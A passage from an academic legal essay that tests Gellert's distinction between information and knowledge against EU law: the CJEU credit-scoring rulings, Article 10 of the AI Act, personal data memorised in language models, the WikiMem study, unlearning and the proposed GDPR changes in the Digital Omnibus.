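Hildebrandt (2023) had already replied to an earlier version of this argument in a September 2023 talk, *Beyond the GDPR?*. She objected that all data inside a computing system are meaning-agnostic. Programs work on relations between signs, but meaning also requires a reference to the world outside language, which she says digital computers cannot make. All the harms of data-driven AI would then be syntactic, so the distinction would be useless for sorting them.

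The objection only partly applies, because the INFO-LEG report is about what information means to humans, not machines. Suppose a shop's model infers that a customer is pregnant and an employee tells her family. The harm depends on what the employee and the family understood, even though the model understood nothing. Hildebrandt's point may be a bigger problem for Gellert. If programs never process meaning, that was as true of a 1970s database as it is of a neural network, so the contrast between the two has to rest on how people use the results.

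Hildebrandt also defends the GDPR more directly, saying that its only real problems are enforcement and compliance. Fundamental rights law doesn't require proof of harm, so a person can complain that a company broke the rules without showing what damage followed. This helps people who can't see how a model has affected them. But better enforcement of Article 22(3) would mostly mean more reviews of individual refusals, and the overfitting example shows that such reviews are insufficient.

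### Two credit scores before the Court

The CJEU has since applied Article 22 to credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether a person will repay a loan by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and whose behaviour it knows. This is very close to what Gellert calls knowledge production. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

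The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave people with no remedy. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic because it hadn't taken the decision, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU prevented this by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

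The ruling applies Article 22 to the company that built the model rather than the lender, because the scoring itself can count as the decision, and that company is able to change the model. Article 22 still applies at the point when the model scores a person, which is the eighth step in Lehr and Ohm's scheme. But the CJEU also held that where national law authorises such scoring, its safeguards must include the duties in Recital 71 to use appropriate statistical procedures and prevent discriminatory effects. This gives the recital's words on method legal weight, at least for one of the three exceptions.

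Germany already had a rule of this kind. Paragraph 31 of its 2017 data protection act allowed companies to use a score only if the underlying data were demonstrably relevant under "a scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method". It also prohibited scores based only on addresses. That ban would have applied to the bank that judged people by their village, though perhaps not if the bank had added one more feature. The referring court seriously doubted that the paragraph was compatible with the GDPR, because the paragraph regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the German court, as the law firm Heuking explains in *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023). Even if the paragraph is incompatible with the GDPR, it shows that a legislature could regulate statistical method within data protection law without first revising the concept of information.

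*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation that Article 22(3) leaves out. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see other scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the information she was given.

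The intervals correspond to the age bands in the publisher's table, so the expert was asking for something the GDPR otherwise hardly touches. The CJEU relied on Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. It held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A formula alone would not be enough, though telling her how far different data would have changed the result might help. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests.

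This brings the law noticeably closer to how a score is produced. An applicant might learn that she would have scored better if she were a year older, and so discover where an age band ends, but she would still have no rule on where it should end. A villager refused a loan might learn that her address counted against her, but not that the bank's estimate was based on ten loans. She would need to know this to challenge the use of her address. Pasquale notes that unions, journalists and campaign groups have begun to use access requests to expose questionable practices. If enough villagers and townspeople compared their answers, they might find a pattern that no single explanation would show.

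## Gellert's proposals and the European rules on AI training data and models

Applicants can get an explanation of a credit score only after developers have built the model. At the end of the article, Gellert suggests rules that would apply earlier, while developers are still preparing data and choosing a method. He spends about one paragraph on these rules and calls them "mere suggestions".

He starts from Hondius's remark that the first data protection laws followed the order of computer operations. Lawmakers could do the same for machine learning, he thinks, by modelling new rules on the DIKW pyramid, which he regards as a summary of the steps involved. He offers four possible elements:

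- People could anticipate the kinds of profile that others may construct and apply to them.
- The law could set requirements for the structure of a dataset.
- It could also set substantive requirements for how developers analyse the data.
- Lawyers could radically reinterpret "personal data" in the light of how machine learning defines data and information.

Gellert doesn't draft any of these rules or choose a branch of law for them. He mentions data protection, anti-discrimination and consumer law, as well as the rules on scientific research, which already cover anonymous data.

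The pyramid is probably the least useful part of Gellert's proposals, since it describes the work of machine learning poorly. A legislature that wanted to follow developers' work step by step would do better to start from a list like Lehr and Ohm's eight steps, which Gellert calls useful but incomplete.

Anticipating profiles would add to current law by letting Marta Klein, the fictional magazine reader, learn what the publisher infers about car enthusiasts in their thirties before it sends her any advertising. But the publisher doesn't know which clusters it will find until it has run the program, so it could at most disclose a profile after finding it and before using it.

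The reinterpretation of "personal data" is hard to assess because Gellert doesn't say what the new meaning would be. If it covered only data that somebody had structured for learning, Klein's invoices would lose their protection. If it covered general patterns, such as a link between cars and comics, it might help people whom a model harms as a group, but would broaden a concept that Purtova already considers almost unlimited.

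### Article 10 of the AI Act

The suggestion about datasets now has a close counterpart in European law. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its Article 10 concerns the data that providers, the companies that develop these systems, use to train, validate and test high-risk ones. Providers must adopt practices suited to the system's purpose, and these must address, among other things:

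- design choices and the origin of the data, including the original purpose of collecting any personal data
- preparation, such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation
- assumptions, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent"
- whether there are enough suitable data, and what to do about gaps
- biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, with measures to detect, prevent and reduce them

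The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

Article 10 names much of what the publisher did to its customer list, and replacing birth dates with age bands is arguably a form of aggregation. The duty to formulate assumptions is the most interesting for Gellert's purposes. A bank that sorted its loan applicants into four area codes would have to consider what an area code is meant to measure. But Article 10 doesn't specify where the bank should draw the boundaries, because it requires suitable practices and sets no standard for particular codings.

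Article 10 would also have helped the villagers whom a bank refused because two loans out of ten had defaulted by chance. A provider that seriously considered the quantity and statistical properties of its data would notice that ten loans are too few. But Article 10 is mostly about data, so it helps less when the data are adequate and the developer chooses a model that overfits them. Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, comes closer to Gellert's idea of substantive rules on the analysis, though it doesn't prescribe a method either.

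The wording of Article 10 fits poorly with Gellert's larger argument. Legislators were writing specifically about machine learning, yet they described data as representing information. In Gellert's account of machine learning, data come first and become information when somebody structures them. The European Union wrote a usable rule on preparing training data without adopting his definitions, which suggests that lawmakers can fill at least this gap without settling what "information" means.

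The resemblance doesn't show that Gellert influenced the Act. The European Commission's White Paper on AI, which Gellert cites, had already proposed requirements for training data in February 2020, four months before the journal accepted his article. Gellert and the Commission may have been responding to the same debate.

Article 10 covers far fewer activities than the GDPR because it applies only to high-risk AI systems. These are either embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, or stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives employment screening, credit scoring and education as examples of the listed uses. The bank's model would therefore be covered, but the publisher's search for comic readers normally would not. When Article 10 applies, it covers anonymous data as well, so it avoids one of the problems of scope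 that Gellert set aside.

No provider has to comply with it yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The leasing industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

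The amendment also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The GDPR restricts the use of data about people's ethnicity, but without such data a bank can't easily check whether its model treats an ethnic minority worse.

### Duties designed for readable records

Article 10 deals with the data that goes into a model. Hallinan and Gellert's 2020 paper is more helpful on what happens to personal data after training. They argue that the GDPR applies to kinds of information that its duties were not designed for.

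Their examples include the sequenced genome and blood samples. A right to a copy of one's data could oblige a laboratory to reproduce a blood sample at great expense. They also discuss neural networks, which may process information that nobody can perceive or understand.

A controller must keep personal data accurate, which seems to require that somebody can inspect the data and check them against the facts. It must also erase data in some circumstances, so somebody has to find the data and confirm that they are gone. Hallinan and Gellert accept that people can do this with some algorithms, such as decision trees, whose branches a person can follow. They doubt that anyone can do it with a complex neural network, where thousands or billions of numbers together determine the result.

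The example is more convincing for erasure than for accuracy. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones without understanding the numbers inside its model, and it can correct an applicant's income before running the model again. But it has no simple way to check whether the model still contains a particular fact about a past borrower.

Hallinan and Gellert do not see their approach as a conceptual challenge to the existing debate on algorithmic transparency, and they leave the question of whether thinking about information brings new insight to further research. In a footnote they allow that other ways of framing the same problems may be "much more fruitful". They are more definite about remedies than Gellert is in his solo article. In their view, data protection authorities could adapt some duties through guidance, but they couldn't add new principles or overrule existing ones.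 Member states could use the exceptions that the GDPR permits, but this would make the law less uniform. They therefore expect that the legislature may eventually have to create separate strands of data protection law for different kinds of information.

### Personal data inside a language model

Before anyone can demand the erasure of data from a model, there have to be personal data in it. European authorities have disagreed about this. In a discussion paper of July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data. Training breaks names and sentences into tokens and leaves only statistical relationships between them, so on this view nothing in the model is a record about Marta Klein. The Danish authority took a similar position, as Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?*

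The Hamburg authority holds that developers still need a legal ground under the GDPR to train on personal data, and that people can exercise their rights over what users type into a system and what it produces. Klein could ask a company to stop its chatbot from producing a false statement about her, but she could not demand a change to the model itself.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different approach in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It concluded that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone, using means reasonably likely to be used, could extract personal data about the people in the training data or obtain it through queries. Authorities must assess this case by case.

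The EDPB's test is better because it depends on whether someone can get the information out. A compressed customer list contains no readable names either, but nobody would call it anonymous when a standard program can restore it. The Hamburg authority could reply that decompression restores the exact original, whereas a language model may produce a plausible guess. That is a good reason to test each model, but not to assume that none of them contains personal data.

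In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) consider whether a model that has memorised someone's medical records violates that person's privacy even if nobody extracts them. They argue that memorisation is a form of processing and needs a legal justification, but that the harm is more serious when the information is easier to obtain or someone uses it outside its original context.

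### What WikiMem measured

The EDPB's test requires evidence about the particular model. Erasure requires evidence about the person concerned, and techniques for "unlearning" data generally assume that the developer already knows what to remove. Staufer developed WikiMem to find out which facts a model associates with a given person.

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. WikiMem covers 243 properties of people, from occupation to blood type, and has more than 5,000 sentence templates to express them. Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. The models had between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The experiment used five properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Staufer phrased each fact in 11 ways and compared the true answer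 with 100 alternatives, such as other occupations.

Simply choosing the most probable answer would be misleading, because some occupations are common for anyone. Staufer instead measures how much a person's name raises the probability of an answer. The calculation uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when a model finds a sentence more probable. It compares the real name with a generic subject, such as "this person", and with jumbled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe":

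score = [NLL(generic) − NLL(real name)] − [NLL(generic) − average NLL(jumbled names)]

Staufer gives the second bracket full weight, so the two generic-subject terms cancel out. The score is the average NLL for the jumbled names minus the NLL for the real name.

Suppose a model gives "biologist" a probability of 4% after Jane Doe's name and 1% after each jumbled name, while "nurse" gets 6% and 5%. "Biologist" scores higher because the real name makes it four times as probable, compared with only 1.2 times for "nurse". If "biologist" also scores higher than all the other alternatives and Doe is a biologist, Staufer counts the fact as memorised for that phrasing.

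LLaMA 3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, had a memorisation rate of 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. These figures come from a strict measure, which the paper describes inconsistently, in one place as the share of phrasings that succeed and in another as a requirement that all 11 succeed. When Staufer required only one successful phrasing, the model's rate for well-known people rose above 80% for every property.

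Staufer concludes that memorisation increases with a person's web presence and with the size of the model. The first finding is clear, since every model did better on well-known people. The evidence for the second is weaker. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached only 18.7% for lesser-known people, less than the much smaller LLaMA model. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, had memorised none of the tested facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, compared with 3 of 100 for LLaMA 3.1-8B. The strength of memorisation, meaning how far the true answer led the others, increased more consistently with size. A regulator couldn't infer from a model's size whether it had memorised facts about somebody like Klein.

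Staufer suggests that the lenient measure may be closer to the legal test, because a determined person can try several phrasings. But an answer can rank high without being extracted. In the invented example, "biologist" ranks above "nurse" on Staufer's score, yet the model gives "nurse" a higher probability and might well output it if asked.

Another problem is that a model may infer details from a name alone, such as associating someone called Tanaka with Japanese without having learned anything about that person. The jumbled names are meant to filter out such inferences, but a jumbled "Tanaka" may no longer look Japanese. WikiMem therefore can't fully separate what a model has memorized from what it infers, which is very close to the distinction Gellert's argument depends on.

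### Retrieval and inference in the same model

KC and colleagues describe more direct evidence that models repeat their training data. Nicholas Carlini and others extracted hundreds of verbatim passages, including names and contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Passages are easier to extract when they are duplicated in the training data or when the user supplies a longer opening.

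Suppose a model's training data included the sentence "Marta Klein, 34, has collected comics since she was at school." A user types the first four words and the model supplies the rest. The information existed before training, and the user has retrieved it. This fits Gellert's description of knowledge communication, except that nobody meant to store the information in the model.

The same model can also produce knowledge. Staufer cites research by Robin Staab and colleagues in which large language models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts, with up to 85% accuracy. If a model inferred Klein's income from her posts about comics, the user would learn something she may never have written down.

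Gellert's two logics are therefore better understood as two uses of a model than as two kinds of technology. He calls for regulation to shift from information technology to "knowledge technology", but rules designed only for inference would not cover the repeated sentence. The older duties have the right aim in that case, because Klein may want the sentence removed from the model for the same reasons she would want it removed from a filing cabinet.

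Removing personal data from a language model is difficult in practice. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its search results, according to figures Staufer cites. It can act on them because its index links search terms to particular documents. KC and colleagues make a similar point about the memory feature in many chatbots, where users can find and delete what the application has saved about them. A language model's parameters, however, contain no separate entry for Klein. Retraining the model without her sentence would remove it, but this is expensive. Cheaper unlearning methods don't guarantee removal, and researchers have often recovered the supposedly removed information.

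Hallinan and Gellert's account explains this failure better than Gellert's contrast between communication and production. The duty of erasure presupposes a record that somebody can find, and training doesn't leave one. The contrast doesn't explain the failure, since the law is hard to apply here to information that already existed.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus, a package that also included the amendments to the AI Act. The AI Act amendments became law in July 2026, but the GDPR changes are still under negotiation.

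One proposal would have changed Article 4(1) so that information did not count as personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if somebody else could. This has little to do with Gellert's idea of reinterpreting the term, because it depends on who holds the information rather than what information is. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

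The Commission also wanted to confirm that developers may rely on their legitimate interests when they train AI on personal data. Under its proposal, a developer that found sensitive data, such as health information, in a dataset or model would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs, which would leave Klein dependent on a filter. Hallinan and Gellert had this kind of tailored duty in mind, since it allows for cases where developers can't erase what a model has learned.

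The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The journalist Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that they rejected the new definition and kept the existing one. The member states also supported the use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards, and clarified the legal ground for training. In *AI*, its statement on the decision, the privacy campaign group noyb complained of "massive loopholes for AI".

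The member states, the European Parliament and the Commission can begin negotiating once Parliament has settled its position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In mid-November 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes to the GDPR as planned on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.
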